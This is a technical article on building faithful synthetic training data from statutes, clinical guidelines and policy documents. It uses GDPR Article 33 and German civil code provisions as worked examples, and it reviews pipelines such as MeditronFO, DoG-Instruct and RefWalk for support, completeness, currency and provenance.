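# Generating faithful training examples from regulations, clinical guidelines and policy documents

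## What these pipelines do and what counts as faithful

Laws, clinical guidelines and policy manuals contain much of what professionals want a language model to know, but they are written for human readers. Developers often use a capable language model to turn these documents into questions and answers, case scenarios or short articles, then train another model on the results. This costs far less than having lawyers or clinicians write every example, but it can produce examples that misstate the rule even though they read well.

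The source text is the statute, guideline, manual or specification that the examples come from. A specification is an AI developer's document describing how its models should behave. A provision is the smallest numbered unit of a source text that states a rule or recommendation. A training example is either a prompt with the desired response or a short document that a developer uses to train a model.

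### Three kinds of training

Continued pre-training trains an existing model further on plain documents by having it predict each next word. Statutes are already plain documents, and developers of legal models use raw legal text in bulk. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025), found that court case documents are the most important type. Guidelines are harder to use because there is little text and it states each fact in only one wording. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) started with all 178 official guidelines of Brazil's public health system, which came to about 5.4 million tokens (word fragments) after they truncated the longest documents. They used four language models to rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and question-answer pairs, producing about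 70 million tokens in all. They chose this approach because earlier research suggested that models learn facts better from varied formats.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts and responses so that it learns to reproduce the responses. A statute doesn't include the email a worried shop owner would send about a provision, or the reply a careful lawyer would write, so both have to be written separately. In law, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 write most of these examples, according to Hou and colleagues.

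In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, contrasts this with imitation, describing tasks for which nobody can easily demonstrate the right path but a program can recognise the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, database lookups and games as suitable domains. Prose guidelines fit less easily because no program can run a treatment plan against a paragraph of text, so developers have to create an answer key.

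Abonizio and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write statements in pairs, one true to the guideline and one with a changed detail, such as the dose or the monitoring interval. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for a correct true-or-false verdict with at least 50 words of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says, a fixed checking program avoids the errors that a learned scoring model would introduce, but it does not catch errors in the answer key. If the model that wrote the key misread the guideline, the program rewards that misreading every time.

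### From source text to trained model

The developer of a pipeline first collects the source documents, extracts the text, divides it into provisions and records where each one came from. A retrieval step then selects the text to give the next model. It may simply take one provision at a time, or it may search for definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document.

The selected text goes to the generator, the model that writes questions, scenarios or documents from it. In grounded generation, the generator has the source text in its context rather than relying on memory. In some pipelines, a separate answering model writes the final response. The generated examples then go through checks. An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. A reviewer model is a language model that accepts, rejects or scores the examples. Human experts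 usually read a sample, and the examples that pass the checks are used for training.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) ran such a pipeline on 14,192 clinical practice guidelines. They gave the generator one full guideline at a time and asked for ten multiple-choice patient cases answerable from that guideline alone. An answering model then tried each case up to eight times, and the team dropped cases where no attempt matched the generator's answer key. They removed overlaps with the test sets, had a clinician and two reviewer models audit samples, and fine-tuned six models on the corpus. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, generated and answered the cases, so a match with the key shows that the model reproduced its own answer, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the guideline.

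"Retrieval" also refers to a step after training. The system in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) fetches passages from financial rulebooks when a user asks a question, and a trained model writes its answer from them. Because this retrieval runs for each question, an operator can swap in an amended rule overnight. Retrieval used to make training examples happens before training, and whatever it misses stays out of the examples.

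A developer can train a model on the documents and also retrieve passages from them at answer time. Abonizio and colleagues tested this on guidelines that had not been used to create question-answer pairs or true-or-false items for training. On true-or-false statements, the base model scored 90.0% with keyword search, while the trained model scored 83.9% without search and 95.3% with it. On open questions, the trained model without search scored 85.4%, higher than the base model's 58.2% with search.

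### Where the method came from

The first widely used recipe, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), used no source text. The team wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 a few at a time, and had it generate new instructions with inputs and outputs. After filtering, they had about 52,000 instructions. One author checked a random sample of 200 and judged 58% of the outputs correct; in 54% of cases, every field was valid. The team considered this good enough because even a flawed example could show a model what following an instruction looks like. That was reasonable for teaching general helpfulness, but it is a poor standard for examples meant to teach a dose or a deadline.

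In 2023 several groups turned to human-written documents. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, kept web text as the response and had a model write an instruction that the text might answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *DoG-Instruct*, objected that documents make awkward answers because parts of them are irrelevant and they aren't written in the style of an assistant. They had GPT-4 produce roughly 3,300 demonstrations of turning a document into an instruction and a response, and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on these. They then used this model, the "wrapper", to convert 20,000 human-written documents.

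They used a token-overlap filter to catch invented content. For each instruction and each response, they computed the share of distinct tokens that also occur in the document, and they discarded the pair if either share fell below a threshold. The final set had 12,426 pairs.

Chen and colleagues also had an annotator check 50 examples from each of several datasets against evidence from search engines. The annotator found factual errors in 12% of the DoG-Instruct responses, compared with 22% and 18% in two datasets that models had generated without source documents. With samples of 50, the gap between 12% and 18% is three examples. An unofficial copy of the backtranslation data also had a 12% error rate, but only 48% of its responses followed their instructions, compared with 96% for DoG-Instruct. The rewriting therefore seems to have made responses fit their instructions better, while any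 reduction in factual errors probably came from using the documents.

Neither the filter nor the annotator's check was designed for rules. The annotator judged whether a response was true, not whether it followed from the document. The filter has a larger gap because it measures how much of the response occurs in the document, but not how much of the document the response leaves out. A response that copies a rule word for word but omits the exception therefore gets a perfect score. Meanwhile, legal developers were also adopting grounding. Hou and colleagues point to two Chinese projects from 2023 that gave the generator reference statutes to reduce fabrication.

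### Support, completeness and currency

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is a short example of what can go wrong. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to report a breach of those data to the supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The controller need not report a breach that is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A notification made after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay.

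Further paragraphs list what the notification must contain, including the likely consequences of the breach and the measures taken to address it. The controller may supply this information in phases. It must also document every breach, even those too minor to report.

An example is supported when every claim in it follows from the source text. It is complete when it keeps the conditions, exceptions and duties that the answer needs. It is current when its source was in effect on the date the example concerns. Suppose a firm asks when it has to report a data breach to the regulator, and a generator produces the three answers below.

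| Generated answer | Support | Completeness | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify the authority without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Give reasons if you are late. Send a copy of the notification to the police." | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| "The time limit for notifying the authority is, where feasible, 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach. A later notification has to give reasons." | Holds | Fails | Holds |
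| "Notify the authority without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Give reasons if you are late." (The question concerns a breach that happened after a hypothetical amendment had cut the limit to 48 hours.) | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Article 33 contains no duty to inform the police. Another law might impose one in a given country, but the first answer would still be unsupported, because an example's support has to come from its source text. A developer who wants the answer to include the police has to add a law that requires informing them to the source text.

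The second answer is harder to catch because each of its sentences is correct, so a checker that goes through them one at a time will pass it. But a firm that has lost a securely encrypted laptop would think it must file a report, when the exception may well apply. If the answer had said that a firm must report every breach, it would also have failed on support. Leaving out an exception often comes close to making an unsupported claim, and a small change of wording can make it one.

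How much an answer must include depends on the question. A reply about the deadline can leave out the required contents of the notification. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, set a stricter standard for answers about financial regulation: a passage must support every sentence of the answer, no sentence may contradict the passages, and the answer must cover every obligation they contain. That standard makes sense when the passages have already been narrowed down to the relevant ones. If it were applied to the whole of Article 33, a good short answer about the deadline would lose marks for leaving out the duty to keep records.

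An example is faithful when it has both support and completeness. Currency needs a separate judgement because it calls for different evidence. Anyone with the source text in hand can check an example for support and completeness, but the wording of a provision does not reveal whether a later version has replaced it. The copy of Article 33 on legislation.gov.uk, the British government's legislation site, carries a notice that this is the text as originally adopted and that changes may have followed. The date in the question matters too. Even after the hypothetical amendment, the third answer would remain correct for a breach that happened before it. (Real amendments to the GDPR were still heading into negotiations in October 2026, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported.)

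### Why an error costs more in training data

The second answer can mislead more people in a training set than in a chatbot's reply to one firm, because training on it can shape what the model tells everyone who asks.

Pipelines also turn each source into many documents. The Brazilian project produced 120 documents from each guideline in the training half, using three formats, four generators and ten samples of each combination. The model was trained on the whole set three times. If text extraction had lost a decimal point in a dose, the wrong dose could have appeared in all 120 documents. An isolated error by one generator is less worrying because the set also contains correct versions, but a generator that regularly drops "unless" clauses leaves few correct versions to outweigh the faulty ones. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that even small amounts of incorrect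 information can do disproportionate damage to a model. *LegalOne* (2026), on a family of legal models, adds that a mistake in memorised statute text can carry through the reasoning that builds on it.

These pipelines tend to lose the citation to the source text. *LegalMidm* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) generated questions, answers and supporting references from Korean statutes and compared three layouts for training. The model scored 0.64 on multiple-choice questions with no reference, 0.56 when it had to write the reference after its answer, and 0.65 with the reference in the prompt. The team adopted the last layout, which was sensible on those scores, but a model trained this way gets no practice in producing references. Other developers do require citations in the response, including Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), who worked from German statutes in *Domain-Adaptation through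 Synthetic Data*. Even then, a model that answers from memory generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its sentence, and may attach the right article number to the wrong rule.

When a system looks up passages at answer time, an engineer can inspect the passage behind a bad answer and replace it. Errors in a trained model are harder to trace, because the model contains no record of which examples taught it a given claim. Developers can address this by storing each example's provenance, a link to the exact document, version and provision behind it. Someone who discovers a mistake about Article 33(1) can then find every example made from that paragraph, correct them and train again. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues consider a comprehensive audit impossible without access to the training data and the pipeline, and most developers of medical models release neither.

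## Preparing the source text and retrieving what the generator needs

A link from an example back to its provision only helps if the developer has kept the version of the provision that the generator was given. The first step is therefore to build a table with one record per provision. Bashir and colleagues offer a good model. They reduced each German provision to three fields (the law, the section number and the text) and kept the original passage boundaries, so that anyone can check a question-answer pair against a fixed span. The section numbers also let them avoid splitting pairs from the same section between the training and test data.

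Three fields were enough for a project that used a handful of laws from one country. A developer who mixes sources needs more. For the breach rule in the GDPR, a fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Regulation (EU) 2016/679 |
| Section identifier | Article 33(1) |
| Text | The paragraph, word for word |
| Issuing body | European Parliament and Council |
| Jurisdiction | European Union |
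| Version | As originally adopted in April 2016, with the web address and date of the download |

The jurisdiction field matters because the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, with the same article numbers, after leaving the EU, so an example stored as "GDPR, Article 33" could come from either version. The issuing body field distinguishes a binding rule from commentary on it. The version field identifies the exact wording, and the developer can add the dates it was in force.

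The identifier has to be unique. Bashir and colleagues give "SGB", the German Social Code, as one of their law identifiers, but the Social Code consists of more than ten books that each start again at § 1, so the record also needs the book number. Paragraph numbers can also be wrong. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) describes a test set built from Korean rules on publicly funded research. Before a final scripted correction, 38% of the items had paragraph references mistakenly carried over from one article to another.

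Gokhan and colleagues spent more than 300 person-hours standardising 40 rulebooks from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. They gave every passage an identifier that shows its place in the hierarchy, converted tables to text semi-automatically, and had GPT-4 describe the figures, with manual corrections. Any later check compares an example with the description instead of the figure, so the original page is worth storing as well.

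### What the collection leaves out

About half of the documents that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used as "clinical practice guidelines" for MeditronFO came from Drugs.com, a commercial website about medicines. It supplied 7,216 documents. The other 15 sources included Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (1,656), guideline articles on PubMed (1,627), the Mayo Clinic (1,184), the World Health Organization (223) and the Infectious Diseases Society of America (94). The team dropped low-quality sources at the request of clinicians who reviewed early output, but it kept Drugs.com.

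Even an accurate page about a drug may not replace a guideline, because it typically covers what the drug treats, the dose and the side effects, while a guideline recommends which treatment to choose for which patient. A generator that has to write a diagnostic case from a drug page may fill in the diagnosis from memory, which grounded generation is supposed to prevent.

The mix of documents also determines the mix of examples. Since each document yields about ten cases whatever its length or authority, roughly half the cases should come from Drugs.com and fewer than 1% from the infectious disease society. A developer who wants a different balance has to set the number of examples per source.

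The MeditronFO sources also come from several countries, whose recommendations can differ. The generator was instructed to explain each answer without mentioning the guideline, so the stored record may be the only place that shows whose advice a finished example follows.

Abonizio and colleagues took all their documents from Brazil's Ministry of Health, so the authority of their sources was not a problem. However, they cut each document at 120,000 characters to fit the generators' context windows. The documents ran from 18,000 to more than 915,000 characters, and the cut shrank the corpus from 26.9 million characters to about 16.6 million, a loss of 38%.

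The median document was 117,000 characters long, so at most half were over the limit and lost text. Those must have lost at least 115,000 characters each on average, almost as much as they kept, and the longest lost nearly seven-eighths of its text. The team accepted this on the grounds that the opening sections contain the diagnostic criteria, treatment recommendations and monitoring parameters. That may well be true of a document that ends with search methods and consent forms, but not of one where a dose table or a chapter on pregnant patients comes late. A reader of the generated examples would be unlikely to notice a missing chapter, because it doesn't produce a wrong sentence. Splitting long documents at their headings and running the generator on each part would avoid the loss but would require more calls.

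Bashir and colleagues used only four bodies of German law: the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law (the constitution). They did not use an existing dataset of laypeople's questions with expert answers because it came from a legal forum and its licence was open to dispute. They could use the legal texts freely, but they lacked real questions and the court decisions that settle what many sections mean in practice.

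Licences also limit what outsiders can check. Many of the guideline licences forbid republication, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues released the generated cases, the list of sources and the scraping code, but not the guidelines. An auditor has to rerun the code and will get the current pages, which may differ from those the generator used. A developer who can't republish the sources can still publish each document's address, download date and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The hash can't recover a lost page, but an auditor can use it to check whether a copy they have found matches the original download. The Brazilian team was able to publish the extracted guidelines along with everything made from them.

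### Whole documents and single provisions

With the records in place, the developer has to decide how much text to give the generator for each example: the whole document, a single provision, or passages found by a search.

The MeditronFO and Brazilian teams supplied whole documents (up to the cut, in the Brazilian case). The generator's input then includes the definitions and exceptions, as long as they are in the same document. But examples are harder to trace to their source passages, and a reviewer who wants to check one dose may have to search a hundred pages. Coverage is also uneven, because ten questions may cover all of a two-page leaflet but will cover only a small part of a long guideline.

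A single provision has the opposite strengths. The reviewer knows exactly where to look, and the developer can work through a code section by section without skipping any. Bashir and colleagues used one section at a time for three of their four difficulty levels. Their instructions required the answer to stay within that section and to cite it.

One of their published examples is based on § 857 of the Civil Code, a single short sentence providing that possession passes to the heir. The generator turned it into a question from a sole heir, who asks whether they must wait for court proceedings before they have access to their late brother's belongings. The answer cites § 857 and says there is no need to wait, because the heir has legal possession immediately. But § 2205 of the same code entitles an executor to take possession of the estate, so the advice may mislead an heir whose brother had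 appointed one. The generator received only § 857, with instructions not to bring in other law. The reviewer model also received only § 857, so it had no basis for rejecting the answer as incomplete. Confining the generator to the source text guards against unsupported claims, but when that text is a single section, it also excludes the exceptions in other sections.

Legal provisions often depend on one another. Article 33 of the GDPR relies on Article 4 to define a personal data breach and on Article 55 to determine which authority is competent. Article 34 adds a duty to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. A generator given only Article 33 could write a correct answer about notifying the regulator, but its answer to "What do we have to do after a breach?" would omit the duty to tell the people affected.

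For their fourth level, Bashir and colleagues supplied two or more sections and told the generator to write nothing if it could not find a scenario that needed them. This level produced 441 of the 23,905 pairs they kept (under 2%). Their published example combines § 857 with a section on the ownership of a married couple's goods and another on the date for calculating gains in a divorce. The question has three parts that each need only one of the sections, so answering it is closer to doing three lookups in a row than to working out how one section changes the effect of another.

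### Generating from search results

Search can bring together passages from anywhere in a collection. The telecoms company Ericsson used it to write troubleshooting examples for network engineers. Its manuals are not law, but the steps would work for any body of technical rules. Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Think Less, Label Better*, describe them in this order:

1. The developer picks an alarm or a topic, such as a type of power failure, and uses it as the search query.
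2. The retriever returns the three most relevant passages. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a language model has extracted from the manuals.
3. A base model, one without training to follow instructions, drafts a question and answer from these passages, with three expert-checked examples as a guide.
4. The retriever searches again, this time with the drafted question as the query.
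5. An instruction-tuned model rewrites the answer using the three passages from the second search.
6. A scoring model checks whether the passages can answer the question, whether they support the answer, whether the technical terms appear in them, and whether the answer is relevant. The developer discards pairs that score too low.

The second search is worth copying because the first finds passages about a topic, and the draft question may depend on a detail they barely cover. The answerability check then catches some cases where the retriever found the wrong material.

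The pipeline generated 813 pairs and kept 273. When the instruction-tuned model wrote everything, 303 of 394 pairs passed, but the questions were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.65 compared with 0.47. When the base model wrote everything, only 13 of 386 passed. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, rewrote the answers and scored them, so the pass rates are weak evidence of accuracy. The checks also compare each answer with only three passages, so they cannot detect that an answer omits an exception if the search did not return the passage containing it.

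*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, published in December 2025) describes a method that searches the open web instead of a company's manuals. A person writes between 8 and 32 examples of the task, each with a text, an instruction and an answer. A program represents these examples as vectors and compares them with 383 million documents from a web crawl, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and WikiHow. Half of the documents it selects are the closest to an individual example, and the other half are the closest to the average of all the examples. A language model rewrites each selected document as a new training example, and a final filter removes near-duplicates.

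This worked for medical exam questions, where accuracy rose from 39.1% after training on the handwritten examples to 48.0% with 25,000 generated ones. For recipes, the dataset got worse as it grew. A judge model preferred the dataset's answers to those of a small Llama model about 40% of the time at 100 and 500 examples, but only 30% at 25,000. The team's initial analysis suggested that the search was finding less relevant documents, as one would expect further down a similarity ranking.

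A bigger problem for regulations is that similarity doesn't show whether a text is authoritative or which version it is. A blog post about a repealed act may resemble the handwritten example more closely than the act in force does. CRAFT also excluded documents longer than 25,000 characters, a limit that would remove most of the Brazilian guidelines. But the method can run on a private collection, so a developer could apply its search technique to a set of provisions that all have complete records, instead of to the web.

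### Finding the right rule in the wrong document

A search engine can retrieve passages from the wrong document when the texts in a collection are alike, even if all of them are authoritative. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, found that over 95% of the passages retrieved from a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements came from a document other than the one that held the answer. The queries named the agreement they were about, but for a question about an agreement with the company Evelozcity, the standard system returned the heading of another firm's contract.

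The cause is how these systems split text. The standard system divided each contract into passages of about 500 characters and turned each passage into a vector separately. A clause about independently developed information reads much the same in hundreds of agreements, and nothing in it identifies the parties once it is separated from the first page.

As a simple remedy, the team used a language model to summarise each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary in front of every passage before indexing it. This roughly halved how often the retriever chose the wrong document across four collections of contracts and privacy policies. Two legal experts helped design a second kind of summary that focused on the features that distinguish one agreement from another, but it did no better overall. In the Evelozcity case, it led the retriever to the right contract but the wrong passage.

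Reuter and colleagues did not test legislation, but statutes ought to cause similar trouble where legislatures copy from one another or where an amended act repeats most of the old one. The two versions of the GDPR are an extreme case. Retrieving from the wrong document is an error that is hard to catch later, because the passage the generator received fully supports its answer. Someone building a training set has an advantage over a chatbot, since they usually know which law they want examples about. They can filter the records by jurisdiction, document and version before searching, and include other documents only where the law refers to them.

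### Following the citations

Legal texts often refer to other provisions that contain the rest of a rule. Ju and Lee used these references to build a test set, RegOps-Bench, and a retrieval method, RefWalk. Their 12 Korean documents form five tiers of authority, from statutes down through decrees, ministerial rules and administrative notices to a practitioners' manual. A statute may impose a duty but leave the conditions to a decree and the amounts to a notice. Ju and Lee represented each article as a point in a network and labelled the links by type, such as citation, delegation to a lower tier or definition of a term. A phrase like "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" produces a delegation link. A program finds these phrases by matching fixed patterns, so building the network needs no language model, and a developer can rebuild it with little computation after an amendment.

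The test set has 231 questions, 56 from an official list of frequently asked questions and 175 that a language model wrote as variations on them. They fall into four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Kind of question | Average rules needed | Complete set found by plain vector search | Complete set found by RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple lookup | 1.31 | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 2 | A condition, or a second rule | 2.19 | 48.1% | 59.3% |
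| 3 | Several steps or documents | 5.69 | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | Several steps with conditions | 6.11 | 5.3% | 10.5% |

The rise from 1.31 to 6.11 rules is partly due to the design, because the number of rules is one of the criteria for assigning a level. The generated questions also need more rules than the official ones, with an average of 4.1 compared with 2.21. When four practitioners reviewed a sample, at least two of them found superfluous rules in about a quarter of the generated questions and in none of the official ones. So six rules is probably too many for a typical hard question. But even the official questions need more than two rules on average, which is more than a generator gets when it receives one provision at a time.

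RefWalk starts by having a language model reduce the question to its core topic and conditions, such as who is acting, when and for what amount. It then makes three queries: the original question, the topic with its conditions, and a combination of the two. The combined query fetches 50 candidate articles. From the best of these, the program follows citation and delegation links one step, giving the articles it reaches a somewhat lower score. A second model ranks all the candidates separately under each query *v*, and the final score of an article *d* depends on its best rank:

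score(*d*) = max over *v* of 1 / (60 + rank of *d* under *v*)

The more common method adds the three values, which favours articles that score fairly well under every query. Taking the maximum keeps an article that only one query ranks highly, such as an exception that shares no words with the question. A penalty on passages from the manual normally puts the statute or decree first.

RefWalk found 63.8% of the required rules among its top ten results, compared with 55.9% for plain vector search. The last two columns of the table use a stricter measure, the share of questions for which every required rule was in the top ten. At the hardest level, RefWalk found every required rule for 6 of the 57 questions, and plain search did so for 3. The American health privacy rules, HIPAA, have a flatter structure, and on 100 questions about them every method found at least 90% of the rules. A developer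 should therefore look at how the source text is organised before building an elaborate retrieval system.

These figures describe a search that begins with a user's question. To generate training examples, a developer can instead start from a provision, collect everything it cites and the definitions of its terms, and then have the generator write a question. This removes much of the guesswork, but it misses related provisions that aren't linked by citations. Sections 857 and 2205 of the German code, for example, don't mention each other, so following references from one would never lead to the other. Ju and Lee filled some of these gaps with rules approved by experts. For instance, the rules automatically add the clause on prior approval to every question about an exception, and the provisions on settlement and disqualification to every question about sanctions. Writing such rules takes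 someone who knows the field, though one rule can be used for many examples.

### Grouping passages by topic

Gokhan and colleagues combined provisions more simply for ObliQA, their set of 27,869 questions on Abu Dhabi's financial rules. They defined 69 topics, such as anti-money laundering, each with a list of keywords, and gathered the related rules under each one. They drew random groups of rules from the same topic and asked GPT-4 for questions that a compliance officer might put to the regulator. An entailment model compared each question with every passage in its group, and the team dropped the passages that did not seem to match.

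At this step, 13,199 of the 19,881 questions that GPT-4 wrote from several passages were left with only one passage. A quarter of the questions written from two passages kept both, and 2% of those written from four kept all four. No question written from ten passages kept more than six.

The likely reason is that two rules can share a topic without depending on each other. One anti-money laundering rule may require staff training, while another sets out how to report a suspicious transfer. Given both, the generator can write a question that needs only one, or join two separate questions with "and". Neither kind of question teaches a model to combine rules. However, the entailment model was small, and a passage does not entail a question in any ordinary sense, so the model may also have removed passages that the answer needed. The dataset would then present some questions as answerable from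 one rule when they need two.

A more direct test would be to remove one passage at a time and have a model answer the question again. If the answer stays the same, that passage was not needed to answer it. Groups built from citations or shared definitions should pass this test more often than random groups, because the law's drafters linked those provisions deliberately.

Questions written this way also tend to be easier to match to their source than real ones. Gokhan and colleagues found that adding information about the surrounding document barely improved retrieval. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had seen only the target passages and so wrote fairly self-contained questions. A compliance officer with a real problem may not know the rulebook's vocabulary and may leave out the fact the answer depends on.

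## Writing examples that teach what a rule says

The format a developer asks for largely determines how closely a generated question resembles a real one. A provision can become a question about its wording, an email from a worried client, an exam question or an encyclopedia article. Most projects combine several formats.

| Format | What speaks for it | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Resembles the way people use a chatbot, and a reviewer can compare the answer with one provision | The question borrows the provision's vocabulary, or merely asks for its number |
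| Patient or client scenario | Gives the model practice in applying a rule to facts | The facts leave one of the rule's conditions open, so the generator guesses |
| Multiple choice | A program can mark the answer | A "wrong" option is acceptable under another guideline |
| Paraphrase | Repeats the same facts in new wording | A recommendation becomes stronger or weaker, or details disappear |
| Encyclopedia-style article | Connects facts that a guideline scatters over many pages | Advice for one group of patients turns into a general statement |
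| True/false pair with one altered detail | Tests exact details, such as a dose | The altered statement is still true |

### Four levels of question from one statute

Bashir and colleagues compared two ways of writing questions from German statutes. The simpler one used a single prompt that asked GPT-4 for questions arising naturally from a section. Under § 857 of the Civil Code (BGB), for example, possession passes to the heir. The published question for this section is which provision governs the inheritability of possession, and the answer is "BGB § 857". Few clients would ask this, and the answer doesn't include the rule itself.

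The second method used four prompts of increasing difficulty:

1. Level 1 asks for up to five questions about the provision itself. For § 857, one question is what happens to a person's possession after their death.
2. Level 2 asks for up to five questions in a client's words and bans the name of the law and the section number from the question. The answer still has to cite them, so the model gets practice in going from an everyday description to the right section.
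3. Level 3 asks for up to three short scenarios that don't copy the statute's wording. In the published example, a tenant has died and the sole heir can't travel for a few days. An acquaintance takes valuables from the flat, arguing that the heir doesn't possess them until he has physically taken them. The answer is that under § 857 the heir already does.
4. Level 4 supplies two or more sections and asks for up to three scenarios that need at least two of them.

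At every level, the answer must come only from the supplied text and cite the law and section. The generator returns its pairs in a fixed, machine-readable structure. Levels 2 and 3 also instruct it to write fewer pairs rather than invent something, but only Level 4 allows it to write none. The Level 4 instruction is slightly contradictory, because it tells the generator to output nothing and also to state that no valid scenario exists. An empty list with a separate field for the reason would be easier to process. This option would be useful at every level, since some provisions, such as an act's effective date, give a client little to ask about.

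A more serious gap is that none of the four prompts requires the generator to include the conditions and exceptions that affect the answer. The team describes Level 1 as covering conditions and exceptions, but the Level 1 prompt mentions neither. The reviewer model is instructed to check that answers are complete, but it can only reject a pair, not repair it. Developers who reuse these prompts should add this requirement to the generator's instructions.

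Levels 1 and 2 supplied 79% of the pairs the team kept, and single-section scenarios supplied 19%. Someone who mainly wants a model to apply rules to facts would need to raise the limit at Level 3.

### Article 33 at each level

The GDPR's rule on reporting data breaches supports examples at all four levels. The examples below follow the German scheme, but their answers also include the relevant exceptions and cite the exact paragraph.

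| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | When can a controller leave a personal data breach unreported to the supervisory authority? | When the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms (Article 33(1) GDPR). The controller must still document the breach (Article 33(5)). |
| 2 | Someone got into our online shop's customer database, and we found out this morning. Do we have to tell the regulator, and how quickly? | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to put your customers' rights and freedoms at risk. Report it without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If you report later, give reasons (Article 33(1) GDPR). |
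| 3 | At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a dental practice discovers that an intruder has copied its patient files. The owner concludes that patients are at risk of identity theft. She wants to wait for a technician's full report, due next Monday, before contacting the regulator. May she? | No. She must report the breach without undue delay and, where feasible, by 9 a.m. on Friday. She can send what she knows now and supply the rest in phases (Article 33(1) and (4) GDPR). |
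| 4 | A theatre discovers that its list of subscribers' email addresses has leaked. It finds that the leak poses some risk to subscribers, but not a high one. Whom does it have to tell? | The supervisory authority, because the leak poses a risk (Article 33(1) GDPR). It need not tell the subscribers, because that duty applies only when a high risk is likely (Article 34(1)), although the authority can order it to (Article 34(4)). |

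The Level 1 answer uses the first and last paragraphs of the article, so the developer should supply the whole article even if the records store each paragraph separately.

Article 33 doesn't explain which breaches are risky, so the Level 3 scenario states that patients are at risk. Without that statement, the generator would have to assess the risk itself, and the prompt forbids assumptions. Article 33 also doesn't explain how to count weekends, which would affect the answer if the practice had discovered the breach on a Friday evening. A 1971 EU regulation counts weekends but guarantees at least two working days in any period of two days or more. The developer would have to supply that regulation or, more simply, set the scenario midweek.

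At Level 4, the answer depends on both articles. Article 33 and Article 8, which deals with children's consent to online services, make a poor pair because whether a company must report a breach and whether consent was valid are separate questions, even if the generator invents a breach at a children's games company. The generator should return an empty list for such a pair.

### Ten patient cases from one guideline

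The MeditronFO project combined scenarios with multiple-choice questions. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the project, includes the full prompt. In it, the generator plays a doctor who writes exams and must produce exactly ten different cases based only on the supplied guideline.

Each case describes a realistic patient, with age, symptoms and examination findings, and includes a clear timeline, where the events take place and where people have travelled. Four or five options follow the question. Wrong options must be common diagnostic mistakes or plausible next steps that are incorrect according to the guideline. The generator then writes a rationale that must not mention the guideline, followed by the correct answer.

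The instruction about wrong options is hard to follow because a guideline mostly covers what to do and leaves many alternatives unmentioned. A generator may treat an unmentioned treatment as wrong even if another country's guideline recommends it. Options that the guideline explicitly rejects or reserves for other patients, such as the dose for a different age group, would be safer to use.

The generator can invent details about the patient without making an example unsupported, since they are part of the question. But these details can change the right answer. If a case about fever includes an invented trip to a region with malaria, the patient may need a test that isn't in the guideline.

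Asking for exactly ten cases is also risky, because a short leaflet may not contain ten distinct things to test. The German prompts avoid this by setting a maximum. The MeditronFO generator did not reliably produce ten anyway. Of the 14,192 guidelines, 30% yielded 11 to 13 cases, 2% yielded fewer than ten, and 71 yielded none. The team kept the extra cases but dropped about 3,900 questions from the whole set as malformed or unusable.

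### What the clinicians changed

Before generating at scale, the team asked four doctors to review its prompts. The panel's expertise included emergency medicine, primary care, paediatrics, surgery and humanitarian response, with experience in Europe, the United States and several African settings. The doctors independently read three sample question-answer pairs for each prompt template and resolved disagreements in discussion. Their review led to four changes:

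- The team refined its limits on "controversial" and "outdated" content so that they would not exclude treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce.
- Each case had to state how the disease had progressed and where the patient was, to make the epidemiology realistic. The likely causes of a fever differ between Geneva and Kinshasa.
- The team separated the rules for questions from the rules for answers. A case could contain misleading details, as a real patient's history often does, but the answer had to keep strictly to the evidence.
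- The team excluded low-quality sources, such as the online medical encyclopedia WikiDoc, and wording that was too specific to the United States.

The second change is easy to see in the published prompts, which ask for a timeline, a location and travel history. The first is less visible. The guideline prompt bans "unproven treatments" but doesn't mention outdated ones. This allows older treatments that some hospitals still need, but keeping the material up to date then depends entirely on whoever selects the guidelines.

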